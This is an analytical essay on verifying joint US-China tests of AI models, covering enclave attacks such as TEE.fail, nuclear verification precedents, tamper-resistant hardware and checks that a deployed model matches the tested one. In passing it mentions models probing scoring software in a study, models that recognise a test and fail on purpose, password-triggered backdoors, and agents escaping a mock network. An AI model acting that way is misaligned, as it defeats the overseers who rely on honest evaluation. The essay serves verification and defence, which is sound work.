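In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. SC Media explains that Intel and AMD chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. By studying the repetitions, the researchers recovered secret keys, including those that sign attestations. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with such keys can also defeat the protection of Nvidia's chips and run AI workloads outside any enclave. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

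The attack requires physical access to the machine. That requirement reassures a bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre, but in a joint test the suspected attacker may own the data centre, so the machine's location decides which side bears the greater risk. Suppose the American host has extracted a signing key. It can then send the inspectors a report with the expected m, their own fresh n, and a key pk that the host created itself. All three checks pass. The inspectors encrypt their questions with pk, and the host reads them and signs whatever score it likes. If the machine were in Beijing instead, China could use the same trick to obtain the weights.

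A key from any genuine chip of the right type might work, including a chip that a government bought and took apart at its leisure. The delegations could prevent this by recording the public keys of the chips in the room and rejecting signatures from any others. They would then have to guard those chips from before the test until after it, and be confident that nobody had already extracted their keys. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, though they note that inspectors' physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology.

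Both sides still have to guard the machine, but the enclave adds protection mainly by reducing how much the guards have to watch. Without it, an administrator with a password could copy the questions or swap the program, and an observer next to him might not notice. The enclave would force him to open the case and attach equipment to the memory, which cameras and seals can detect. It also produces a signed record that each government can check in its own country.

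Some attacks work without opening the case. One kind exploits a side channel, which is an unintended trace of a computation, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. It also lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that broke the integrity protection of AMD's enclaves using only software. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw in how AMD's processors checked the signature on microcode, the chip's lowest-level instructions. The flaw made it possible to load malicious microcode.

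The last flaw weakens an argument by Trask, Messing and colleagues. They accept that users cannot inspect the closed firmware, but consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, so nobody can use it to target one victim. This holds only as long as the chip reliably rejects firmware from anyone but the manufacturer, which AMD's chips failed to do for a time.

Attestation lets users reject a version once its flaws are public, but intelligence agencies look for flaws that are not public and have good reason to keep them secret. Discovering a flaw can also cast doubt on old results. If researchers found in 2028 that somebody could have forged attestations on the machines used in 2026, the signed records from 2026 would still pass every check, and nobody would know whether to believe them. The delegations should therefore keep the encrypted weights and questions so they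 can repeat an important test on newer hardware.

### The chip maker's keys

Everything so far assumes that the chip maker is honest and keeps its keys safe. The chip maker vouches for each chip with a certificate, and anyone who obtained the key used to sign those certificates could vouch for a chip that doesn't exist. A cloud customer can assume that Intel has no interest in helping Google read a competitor's files, because Intel's business depends on its reputation. The assumption is weaker between states, because a government might order a company to sign something and forbid it to tell anyone, and the suppliers in all three trials are American.

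Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of enclave, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. They note that this improves integrity at the expense of secrecy. The trade-off is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that somebody has broken a given make, and assume that k makes fail independently. A forger has to break all of them to produce a consistent false result, but a spy needs to break only one:

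P(forged result) = q^k
P(leaked secret) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q = 10%, using three makes of enclave instead of one lowers the probability of a forged result from 10% to 0.1% but raises the probability of a leak from 10% to 27%. The host would want one make because it cares most about the weights, while the inspector would want several. They could compromise by running the secret model on one make and using the others to run an open-weight model with the same test program. Agreement between the makes would show that the program scores correctly, but it would not rule out a forgery that began only with the secret model.

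### Large models and agents

The Google trial used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such chips for the parameters alone. The chips must exchange intermediate results for every token, and an attacker who could read those exchanges might learn a great deal about the model. So each chip needs to attest to the others, and the connections between them need encryption.

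Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves on AI chips did not support using several chips at once. That is probably no longer true of the products on sale. Unmitigated Risk reports that in May 2025 Google announced confidential machines with H100 chips, intended for training and running models on clusters. But a cluster can also divide up many small jobs, which is easier than running one huge model across all its machines. In August 2026 Trask, Messing and colleagues still described evaluation on many machines connected by encrypted links as their next milestone. So the published trials cover models that fit on one chip, while the models that worry governments are probably much larger.

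More chips also create more side channels. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in their account of the first trial that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about a model. To prevent this, the host could make the chips send messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals, though this would slow the computation somewhat.

Testing agents is harder still, because a cyberattack test needs a mock network, whereas all three trials used fixed prompts and collected the answers. If the network is inside the enclave, the delegations have to approve and attest to a large amount of software, much of it deliberately unpatched. If it is outside, the program needs a connection to carry the agent's commands, which the rule against network calls was meant to prevent.

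It would be better to run the model weights and the test environment in separate enclaves, each with its own attestation, and encrypt the link between them. The scoring program should have a third enclave, because models in the British study of rule-breaking probed the scoring software. This gives both sides much more code to approve, but it keeps an agent that takes over the whole mock network away from the weights and the score.

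Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that attestation might help contain an agent, because if a model tried to change its weights or its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. But the mechanism they describe computes the hashes when software loads, so it wouldn't detect later changes. They give the example of an administrator who logs in and changes the code after the enclave has sent out its signed hash. An agent that found a flaw in the running software could do the same. Catching it would require a separate program that keeps checking the software during the run.

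An enclave can also make containment harder. The layer that hides the inspectors' tasks from the host also hides the agent from the host's security staff. A live monitor outside the enclave would receive only encrypted data. The monitor could run inside the enclave if both delegations approved its code, and its output could be limited to a signal that stops the run. The host would then have to trust the automatic monitor, because it could not read the transcript that triggered an alarm. Alternatively, the inspectors could let the host's staff watch and accept that the staff would learn the tasks during the run.

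The agent's actions are not part of the starting software, so the attestation doesn't cover them. To record them, the enclave can hash each command and reply together with the previous hash, and have the chip sign the final value. Both states could take this value home, since it reveals nothing about the attack. In a dispute, they could open the full transcript kept in the site's safe and check it against the signed value to confirm that nobody had removed or changed a line.

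### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptographers have methods that would replace trust in the chip maker with mathematics. In a zero-knowledge proof, the host runs the model on a question x, obtains an answer y and computes a proof π. The inspector, who already has the hash h of the weights, runs a check

Verify(h, x, y, π) → accept or reject

and learns from it that the model with hash h really gave this answer to this question, but nothing more about the weights. The host can own the building, the chips and the company that made them without being able to fake an acceptable proof. However, the host has to see x in order to run the model. A zero-knowledge proof by itself therefore solves the inspector's problem of believing the result, but does nothing for the secrecy of the test.

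Secure multiparty computation protects both secrets. Each side splits its numbers into random-looking shares. The host could split a weight of 7 into 3,214 and −3,207, keep one share and send the other to the inspector's computer. That share alone reveals nothing about the weight. Each computer can add numbers using only its own shares, but the two generally have to exchange messages to multiply or compare numbers. In homomorphic encryption, the inspector sends an encrypted question, and the host computes an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. The inspector would still need some evidence that the host had used the right model.

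In April 2026, Bicakci judged zero-knowledge proofs still computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Homomorphic encryption is impractical by several orders of magnitude for such models, and multiparty computation has similar overheads, along with communication that scales poorly as models grow. Schnabl and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge methods as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. Neither paper measured the overhead on a frontier model, so any precise figure would be a guess.

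If a method made testing 1,000 times slower and more expensive, one run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the British range would cost $168,000 instead of $168, and 300 runs would cost about $50 million. Either government could pay that. But each run would take 21 months instead of 15.4 hours, and running them in parallel would not shorten any of them. The developer would have replaced the model several times before the delegations had an answer.

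Short tests might become practical much sooner. A test of 300 questions, at about 1,000 tokens each, uses about 300,000 tokens, or 0.4% of one agent run. If the cost of these methods falls, delegations could use them first for biology knowledge tests and continue to use enclaves for cyberattack tests.

They could also combine the two. Bicakci suggests leaving the model in an enclave and using multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption only for small sensitive steps, such as adding up scores. In a joint test, one such step would be comparing the number of successes with the inspector's classified threshold. This is the millionaires' problem again, with two numbers no larger than 300, so the slowdown would hardly matter. The host would learn whether its model passed but would not see the threshold, even if it could read everything in the enclave. It could still narrow the threshold down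 over repeated tests.

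## Equipment that neither side can rig

Cryptographic proofs are too slow for long agent tests, so for now the delegations would depend on physical machines: the computer that runs the model, the meter at the boundary and the device that signs the log. Someone has to build and deliver each machine, and the other side will wonder whether it contains anything hidden.

Nuclear arms control engineers met this problem earlier and divided it in two. The host needs certification, which means confidence that a device brought near a secret object will not leak anything about it. The inspector needs authentication, which means confidence that the device measures the right thing and reports it accurately. (In computer science, "authentication" usually means checking someone's identity.) According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, such a system can succeed only if both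 parties fully trust how the device works.

Equipment supplied by one side fails one of the two conditions. If the host builds a warhead detector, it knows the detector won't leak its secrets, but it may have wired the green light to come on whatever is in the container. If the inspector builds the detector, the inspector can trust the light, but the host has to worry about a hidden memory chip or transmitter. Letting the suspicious side check the device doesn't solve the problem, because a thorough check requires time alone with the device, during which that side could alter it.

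### Two nuclear explosions in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union worked out in detail how to monitor nuclear tests with equipment that neither side could rig. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over verification delayed ratification until 1990. Distant seismic stations could estimate the size of an explosion, but the American government wanted to measure it from close by. In *Interview with Troy Ernest Wade II, June 16, 2004* (2004), Wade, a senior official at the US Department of Energy during the dispute, explains that instruments that close to a bomb can record more than its yield, and the extra data may reveal how the country testing it designs its weapons.

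In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try measuring real nuclear explosions at close range. Their Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September, according to an American statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Both teams brought their own instruments to both sites to compare methods, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *Lab-to-Lab*.

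The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a second hole next to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses sent down the cable bounced back from the crushed end. If a pulse travels at speed v and its echo returns after time t, the remaining length of cable is

L = v × t / 2

A larger explosion drives the shock wave faster, so engineers could calculate the yield from how quickly L shrank.

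For this, the Americans needed a perfectly straight hole 30 metres from the bomb. Wade recalls that the Soviets warned they could not drill one, tried when the Americans insisted, and failed. He expected the experiment to collapse when the Americans offered to drill the hole themselves, but the Soviets agreed. The US Air Force flew a drill rig weighing about 50 tonnes to Semipalatinsk, and later about 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment, according to the centre's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. Wade says the hole cost roughly $12 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada explosion cost another $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors.

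The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the work at the two sites with making ratification possible. It also quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and thought that personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the monitoring methods. The experiment showed that each side could tolerate the other's instruments beside its bombs and that the instruments worked there. It was a weaker test of how well they resisted cheating, since neither government had much to gain from falsifying a demonstration.

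### Two sets of everything

The negotiators also had to guard against instruments that somebody had secretly modified. Wade traces their solution to a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, under which the inspecting side would send two complete sets of equipment and the host would take them apart and choose which one the inspectors could use. Both countries prepared for this at great expense but never did it under that treaty. The verification protocol of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in force since December 1990, turned the idea into a full procedure:

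1. The inspectors send a sample set with circuit diagrams. The host has 45 days to examine every component and reject any that it considers too intrusive or unsafe.
2. At least 45 days before anyone installs the sensors, the inspectors deliver two identical sets of the main equipment in sealed containers.
3. The host picks one set for use and adds its own seals. It may examine the other alone for up to 30 days.
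4. For the sensors and their cables, the host mixes the two sets while the inspectors watch, deals the pieces at random into two new sets, and then chooses.
5. The inspectors install in each cable a device, supplied by the host from types that both sides have approved, that cuts off any signal unrelated to the yield.
6. Whenever the inspectors leave their recording cabin before the test, both sides seal it. Neither may break the seals unless the other is watching.
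7. After the explosion, the inspectors make two identical copies of the data. The host picks one, and the inspectors keep the other and no further data.

The inspectors can authenticate the equipment because they built it and because the seals and observers make it hard for the host to alter. The host can certify the equipment by taking apart the duplicate and using the device that blocks unrelated signals. The last step applies the same method to the data, since inspectors who hid something extra in one copy could not know whether they would keep that copy.

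Duplicates protect the host only if taking a set apart would reveal a modification. Let d be the probability that it does. Inspectors who rig one of two sets get it into use half the time. If they rig both, a rigged set always goes into use, and the host misses the modification with probability 1 − d. A supplier's best chance of cheating successfully is therefore 50% if d is 90%, but 80% if d is only 20%. More sets help. With n sets, of which j are rigged and one goes into use, the chance of success is

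(j / n) × (1 − d)^(j − 1)

With ten sets and d at 20%, a cheating supplier does best by rigging four or five, which gives about a 20% chance of success. This assumes that each examination of a rigged set has an independent chance of finding the modification. If the host has no method that could reveal it, d is zero, and the supplier can safely rig every set.

### A device that answers yes or no

Measuring a warhead can reveal secrets even when neither side has rigged the equipment. Plutonium gives off gamma rays that show its mixture of isotopes (forms of an element that differ in atomic weight), and a nuclear-armed state may consider the exact mixture in its warheads secret. An information barrier takes the full measurement, compares it with an agreed criterion and releases only an unclassified answer.

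In 2007, Britain and Norway began developing a device that estimates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in an object (*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, 2015). It shows a pass if the ratio exceeds an agreed threshold, but doesn't reveal the exact ratio. The Norwegian research foundation NORSAR (2012) describes the aim as a robust, simple and fairly cheap system, which inspectors would combine with other techniques to track sealed containers. The finished device runs on batteries and uses standard commercial electronics.

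Britain and Norway agreed on a design and built two prototypes from it in 2009, one in each country, according to a UK government presentation (2012). They first field-tested the prototypes that June at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector, as the UK government (2010) reported to a treaty conference.

At first, the two teams used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium so that they could discuss every reading without revealing weapon secrets. This made the joint design much easier, but cobalt could not show how well the device would work on plutonium. In autumn 2012 the teams measured real plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland, and then had to modify the device to make its results more accurate. In 2014 they checked the improved analysis against internationally recognised standard samples.

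By 2015 the device could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom had not yet settled how to interpret a pass in a working weapons facility, where the inspector does not know what is in the container. An exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010 had shown how hard this would be. Norwegian inspectors asked to see a storage building and plan their measurements, but the British hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. The Norwegians therefore could not judge how well the seals or the detector would work on the container, or whether the host could "spoof" the detector with a false signal, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

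An untampered detector can still give a false result if the host controls what is put in front of it. The equivalent trick in an AI test would be to load a weaker model onto an untampered computer. The British and Norwegian teams also came from allied countries whose governments both wanted the device to work, an advantage that American and Chinese teams would lack.

### From instruments to AI computers

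The boundary meter is the easiest piece of equipment to adapt. Suppose Chinese inspectors want their own meter at an American site, and the Americans fear that it records more than the amount of traffic. The inspectors could bring ten identical meters. The Americans would choose one for use and take the other nine apart, and both sides would seal the chosen meter. The delegations could use the same procedure for cameras and log-signing devices.

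Simple parts make such checks more reliable. A processor from the 1970s has only a few thousand transistors, which engineers can inspect under an optical microscope, and its makers could hardly have rigged it for an AI test half a century later. It is far too slow to run a language model, but it could count the successes in 300 runs and release the total only when both delegations turn a key.

An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so a deliberate flaw may be very unlikely to be found. The delegations would do better to keep the list of components they must trust short and assume that the AI chips could be rigged. They could lock the chips in the shielded weights room, pass all their output through a simple device, and destroy them after the test. Even if a chip secretly copied the weights, it would then be very hard to get them out. This arrangement helps the host more than the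 inspector, because a rigged chip could still make the model perform badly.

Random selection offers the inspector some protection against that. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply it to a proposed device, the flexHEG. This is a small security processor, enclosed with an AI chip, that would make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and enforce rules on what it may do. They suggest that overseers test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and photograph their internal structure in detail. If a manufacturer rigs n devices and overseers sample a fraction p of them, the chance of sampling at least one rigged device is

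1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1,000 devices are rigged and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, the sample will include at least one of them 63% of the time. That is useful against a state that wants to rig a whole data centre. But a joint test might use only 16 chips, and Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model. The sample would miss a single rigged device 99.9% of the time.

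They also recommend giving each customer a random collection of devices, which would help more in a small test. If the inspectors draw their 16 chips at random from a warehouse of 1,600, a single rigged chip has a 1% chance of being among them. The supplier would have to rig about 70 chips for a 50% chance of getting at least one into the test. If the inspectors then took apart 160 of the remaining chips, they would almost certainly open a rigged one, though they would still have to recognise the flaw. They would have to finish these checks before the host loaded its weights. American export controls on advanced chips might force Chinese engineers to do the work in the United States, away from their best laboratory equipment.

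None of this helps if the flaw is in the design, because every copy then has it and there is no clean chip for comparison. Open designs make such flaws easier to find. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra, open-source projects that governments could fund to produce security chips and the software for them. Attestation, the chip's signed statement of what it is running, depends on firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip. Open firmware would let both sides read that code.

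Even a public design can arouse suspicion. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think rivals could reduce the danger by designing components together and justifying every choice, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. Shih and colleagues also discuss how to advance mutually trusted research and development on verification. But a joint design would take time and could not include secrets that either side wanted to keep out of its rival's chips.

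The delegations also need enclosures that show whether anyone has opened them. Under the nuclear protocol, each side used its own seals and checked them before removal. A flexHEG enclosure would also disable the device when it detected tampering. Aarne and Petrie consider physical protection harder to verify than software or a chip's logical design, because engineers cannot prove it correct in the same way. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. A practical lesson from the 2010 exercise is that the cabinet itself should not be secret. If the computers sit in an ordinary cabinet, inspectors can buy the same type, try to break into it at home and choose their seals based on what they find.

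### American chips and Chinese chips

If China inspects an American model on American chips, the United States can be fairly confident that the model's weights are secure. China, however, has to worry that the chips will reveal its test tasks to the host, weaken the model's answers, or sign a false report about the software they are running. Chinese engineers might find no flaw and still suspect one, because a chip maker knows its own design far better than an outside examiner.

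If the test ran on Chinese chips, China could trust the result more. But the United States would be loading the model's weights, one of its most valuable secrets, onto hardware from the state most interested in stealing them. A hidden circuit could save part of the weights or leak an encryption key through small changes in power use. The American developer would also have to adapt its software to unfamiliar chips. If the model then failed more often, the two sides might disagree about whether the model or the adaptation caused the failures. When American inspectors test a Chinese model, the two governments' worries are reversed.

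The two sides could buy equipment from a neutral country, but they may not find a capable supplier that both consider independent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. In Belfield's view, this concentration also has an advantage, because it makes advanced chips easier to track.

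Aarne and Petrie propose another way to avoid choosing between suppliers. Each bloc would make a security processor to the same specification, and every output would pass through both. If their results differed, the device would lock down. China and the United States could then each trust their own processor to block a backdoor in the other's. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs.

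This arrangement protects secrets better than running the same test on several makes of enclave, because a rigged processor cannot send anything out through the normal channel unless the other processor's output matches. But either side can stop the test by making its processor's output differ, so the delegations would have to count a lockdown under the same rules as any other stopped run.

The matching also covers only the security processors. An American AI chip could be designed to give poor answers, and both processors would pass them on unchanged. Duplicating the AI chips would cost much more than adding a second small processor. Aarne and Petrie imagine that the second processor might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

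### What engineers have built so far

Today's AI hardware and software do not provide trustworthy verification that also preserves privacy, according to the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. Several groups are working on parts of this problem. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes equipment that data centres could add to existing computers under an agreement between rival states. Amodo, an engineering firm, names the 1988 experiment as an inspiration in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its pilot taps a cluster's network traffic and repeats some of the computation to check it.

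Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the most relevant project for equipment that a hostile party might attack. Lucid, a startup, is adding monitoring hardware to two eight-chip Nvidia H100 servers at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads on them. The hardware is meant to check claims about where the servers are, what they are used for, and which model they have loaded.

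A separate management board starts before the server, checks the firmware of its components and signs measurements of its power use. A programmable network card limits and records traffic without storing its contents. Another computer inside the cluster compares these signals with a signed description of the permitted job and issues a receipt. Anyone trying to cheat would have to make several independent measurements agree, which is harder than forging one. But the claim about which model is loaded still depends on attestation by the processors, so a rival would have the same doubts about the companies that make them.

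Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute plans the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance. Both agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The institute's attackers will try to replace firmware, fake attestations and power readings, send data through hidden channels and physically tamper with the machines. Within the 18-month project, Lucid wants to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%, detect unauthorised movement of the chips and excess network traffic, and fix every serious vulnerability the tests uncover.

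A 10% error would be too large if the power meter were the only control. In a week-long test, it is nearly 17 hours of the whole machine's time, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British cyber range. A host might hide an extra run in that margin, so inspectors would need the other measurements to detect it.

| Project | Equipment | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid's European testbed | 16 H100 chips with added monitoring | Targets and attack rules published, results still to come |
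| Lucid's site in Sunnyvale, California | One cabinet in a working data centre | Open to researchers' applications, with no guarantee of AI chips |
| Amodo's pilot | One rack of Nvidia H200 chips | In development |
| Cankaya's system | Add-on monitoring for existing data centres | Working draft that invites criticism |
| FlexHEGs | Security processor and tamper-resistant enclosure | Design proposal |

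The Sunnyvale entry comes from Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*. None of these projects has yet published a successful defence of a complete system against a capable attacker. Aarne and Petrie expect early flexHEGs to be improvised devices that may not be designed to earn international trust.

Lucid says that its system is not treaty-grade, and that nobody has solved how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. The scaling problem matters less for a joint sandbox than for monitoring a country's data centres. Sixteen H100 chips have just enough memory for a model with one trillion parameters. Thirty parallel runs would probably need more machines, but nothing close to 100,000 chips.

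Rivals would find it harder to reproduce Lucid's separation of builders and attackers. A European institute has little reason to hide a flaw it finds, but American or Chinese government hackers might keep one for later use and report that the system had survived their attack. Each delegation could trust its own attackers' findings, but a clean report from the other side's attackers would be weak evidence. The two sides would therefore also want attackers from countries or companies with less interest in the test's secrets, and could pay them for each flaw they disclosed.

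### Where the warhead analogy breaks down

The precedents help most with equipment that counts, records or blocks something, and less with judging a model. The composition of a piece of plutonium hardly changes. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years and plutonium-240 one of about 6,560 years, so the ratio that the British-Norwegian device measures rises by less than 0.1% over a decade. By contrast, a developer can change a model's abilities in an afternoon by training it further or giving it a better tool.

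Calibration is also harder for AI models. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, inspectors can demand a second explosion with a standard set-up as a reference when the first has an unusual one. Britain and Norway had standard plutonium samples. The delegations could rehearse on an open-weight model and check every reading, but the move from cobalt to plutonium shows that a successful rehearsal may not carry over. A secret model could be much larger than the open one, use different software or respond better to methods not tried in the rehearsal. Unlike plutonium, which gives off the same gamma rays whether or not an inspector is in the room, a model may also recognise a test and fail on purpose.

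The wider comparison between AI chips and nuclear material has limits too. Belfield finds it appealing because frontier training depends on scarce, expensive and countable chips, but he concedes that the case would weaken if developers no longer needed such large concentrations of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) points out that computing power has far more civilian uses than fissile material. Undeclared weapons-grade plutonium is good reason for alarm, but a room full of undeclared AI chips might be running either a cyberattack or a customer-service program.

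A jointly built device could release a pass or fail for a model, as an information barrier does for plutonium. Plutonium passes if a physical ratio is above a threshold. A model would pass if it succeeded in fewer than, say, 5% of runs with a particular set of instructions, tools and budget. Better seals and simpler chips can make the count of those runs trustworthy, but an attacker with better tools might still get the model to succeed far more often.

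## Proving that the tested model is the one in use

Inspectors learn about only one model file from a joint test, even if the seals hold, the log is complete, and the model fails all 300 attacks. The developer may keep a stronger model elsewhere, train the tested model further after the inspectors leave, or give it tools that the test did not include.

Amodo, the engineering firm behind one of the hardware pilots, treats the claim that the tested model is the one in use as needing its own proof. Even an honest developer can be wrong about this. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The fault kept the model from choosing the most likely next tokens, so customers got much worse answers than the model could give.

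### From the test room to the service

The host could connect a test to the model in use in four steps:

1. Before the test, the host gives the inspectors a commitment, a hash that fixes what it will submit without revealing it.
2. The test computer checks the submitted files against the commitment before loading them.
3. Whenever the developer changes the model, the host issues a new commitment and records how the new version arose from the old one.
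4. Once the model is in service, the inspectors pick some of its outputs at random. A computer they trust gives the same inputs to the committed copy and compares the results.

The commitment should cover the whole package, for example

c = H( H(W) ‖ H(P) ‖ H(T) ‖ H(K) )

where W is the weights, P the standing instructions, T the tools and K the code that runs the model. A host could still commit to a weak model, let the inspectors test it and put a stronger one into service. Sampling outputs exposes this trick, because the weak model would not reproduce the strong one's answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, suggests a more direct check in MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's 2024 study. Secure enclaves would confirm that the weights are the same in the test and in deployment. But a state might forge an enclave's signature, so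 the inspectors should check the outputs too.

The tested and deployed models will often differ for the innocent reason that only the deployed one has safeguards. If the developer added these by training the model to refuse certain requests, the weights change and the two versions have unrelated hashes. The host therefore has to commit to both versions and show that they differ only by the safeguard training.

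*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to keep such a record for further training and for ordinary use. The provider divides the computation into blocks and records hashes of the model's state at the boundaries. To check a block, a customer reruns it inside an enclave and compares the result with the record, allowing for small numerical differences. Different machines can check different blocks at the same time.

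Checking only a few blocks would be risky between rivals. If the host hid harmful training data in one block out of 1,000, a random check of 50 blocks would find it 5% of the time. To be sure, the inspectors would have to rerun every block, which would take about as much computing as the original training. That may be acceptable for a short round of safeguard training, but not for the months of training that produce a frontier model.

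Even a perfect record of a change doesn't show how it affected the model's abilities. The 300 runs discussed earlier would take roughly a week, so if the developer updated the model every week, the inspectors' results would always be for the previous version. The delegations could agree on a short test for minor updates and a full one for larger changes, but they would have to define "larger". The amount of further training is easy to measure but a poor guide to its effect, since a modest amount can bring out a dormant ability.

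Tools are even harder to specify in advance. Customers often run an agent's tools on their own computers, and the host cannot commit to software that a customer will write next month. The inspectors can partly allow for this by testing the model with better tools than the service provides.

### Why a rerun may not match

The last step is to run the same model on the same input and check whether it produces the same text. In practice, it often does not. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 twice, the total stays at 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

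An AI chip splits each long sum among many units working in parallel. The order of the additions can affect rounding, and that order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests the chip is processing together. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same model can give different outputs on different chips even with the same input and random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). The rounding differences are tiny, but *EigenAI* (2026) explains that they can change which token the model produces. They can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely. The model then bases the rest of its answer on that token, so the two texts diverge.

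Each rival would prefer to do the checking on its own chips, but if Chinese inspectors reran American outputs on Chinese hardware, they would see mismatches even if the host was honest. They might then accuse the host of cheating, or get used to mismatches and miss a real substitution.

One solution is to repeat the original conditions exactly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports that many fast systems already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, the low-level software and the number of requests processed together stay the same. The host would have to log these details for every output. To repeat the computation, the inspectors would need the same type of chip as the host, which they may not trust. Cankaya and colleagues suggest controlling all information that enters and leaves that chip, or imitating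 its rounding in software on another machine.

Developers could also run models in integer arithmetic. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes this approach. The order of addition makes no difference with whole numbers, so different makes of hardware give identical results as long as the model, its settings and the processing schedule are the same. However, the developer would have to use integer arithmetic in the service it actually runs, because an integer version of the model would not reproduce the ordinary version's outputs. The paper also does not provide a complete verification protocol, and leaves open how to choose the samples and what kind of attacker the protocol must withstand.

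Karvonen and colleagues instead accept small differences and measure whether they are larger than rounding would explain. They tested whether their method could recognise a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. Given a random 300-token sample from the compressed model and another from the original, the method rates the compressed model's sample as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

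This is good evidence that the method would catch a developer who quietly serves a cheaper version to everybody. It is weaker evidence that the method would catch a host that alters the model very selectively. Somebody could train a model to drop its safeguards only when it sees a secret password, and it might behave almost exactly like the tested version on all other inputs. To detect the change, the inspectors would then have to sample a conversation that contained the password.

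### How many outputs to check

Let f be the fraction of outputs that come from some other model, and suppose that each check recognises such an output. The chance that n independent random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of outputs from another model | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

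The number of checks needed does not depend on how many outputs the service produces, as long as the inspectors sample only a small part of them. About 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detecting a substitution in 0.1% of outputs. If each check covers 300 tokens of output, the total is 900,000 tokens, about 1% of the number in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British cyber range. The computer would also have to process the text that preceded each passage, but either state could easily supply the computing power.

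Sampling is much less useful when substitution is rare. If an American agency used a secret model for 300 attack runs on a service that handled a billion conversations over the same period, the runs would make up 0.00003% of conversations, and inspectors would need about 10 million checks to be likely to find one. They could reduce that number by sampling more heavily from long, compute-heavy sessions, since attacks by AI agents tend to be long. The agency could respond by splitting its work into short sessions or keeping it off the declared service altogether.

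If a check recognises a substituted output only half the time, the inspectors need twice as many checks. False alarms are a greater danger to the agreement than missed substitutions. Even if only one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm, an honest host has a 26% chance of at least one in 3,000 checks. The delegations should therefore agree in advance to rerun the computation under its exact original conditions after any mismatch, and to make an accusation only if the mismatch persists.

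The host also must not know beforehand which outputs the inspectors will pick, or it could use the tested model for those and another model for the rest. It therefore has to commit to all its outputs before the inspectors choose some at random.

### Recording everything that leaves

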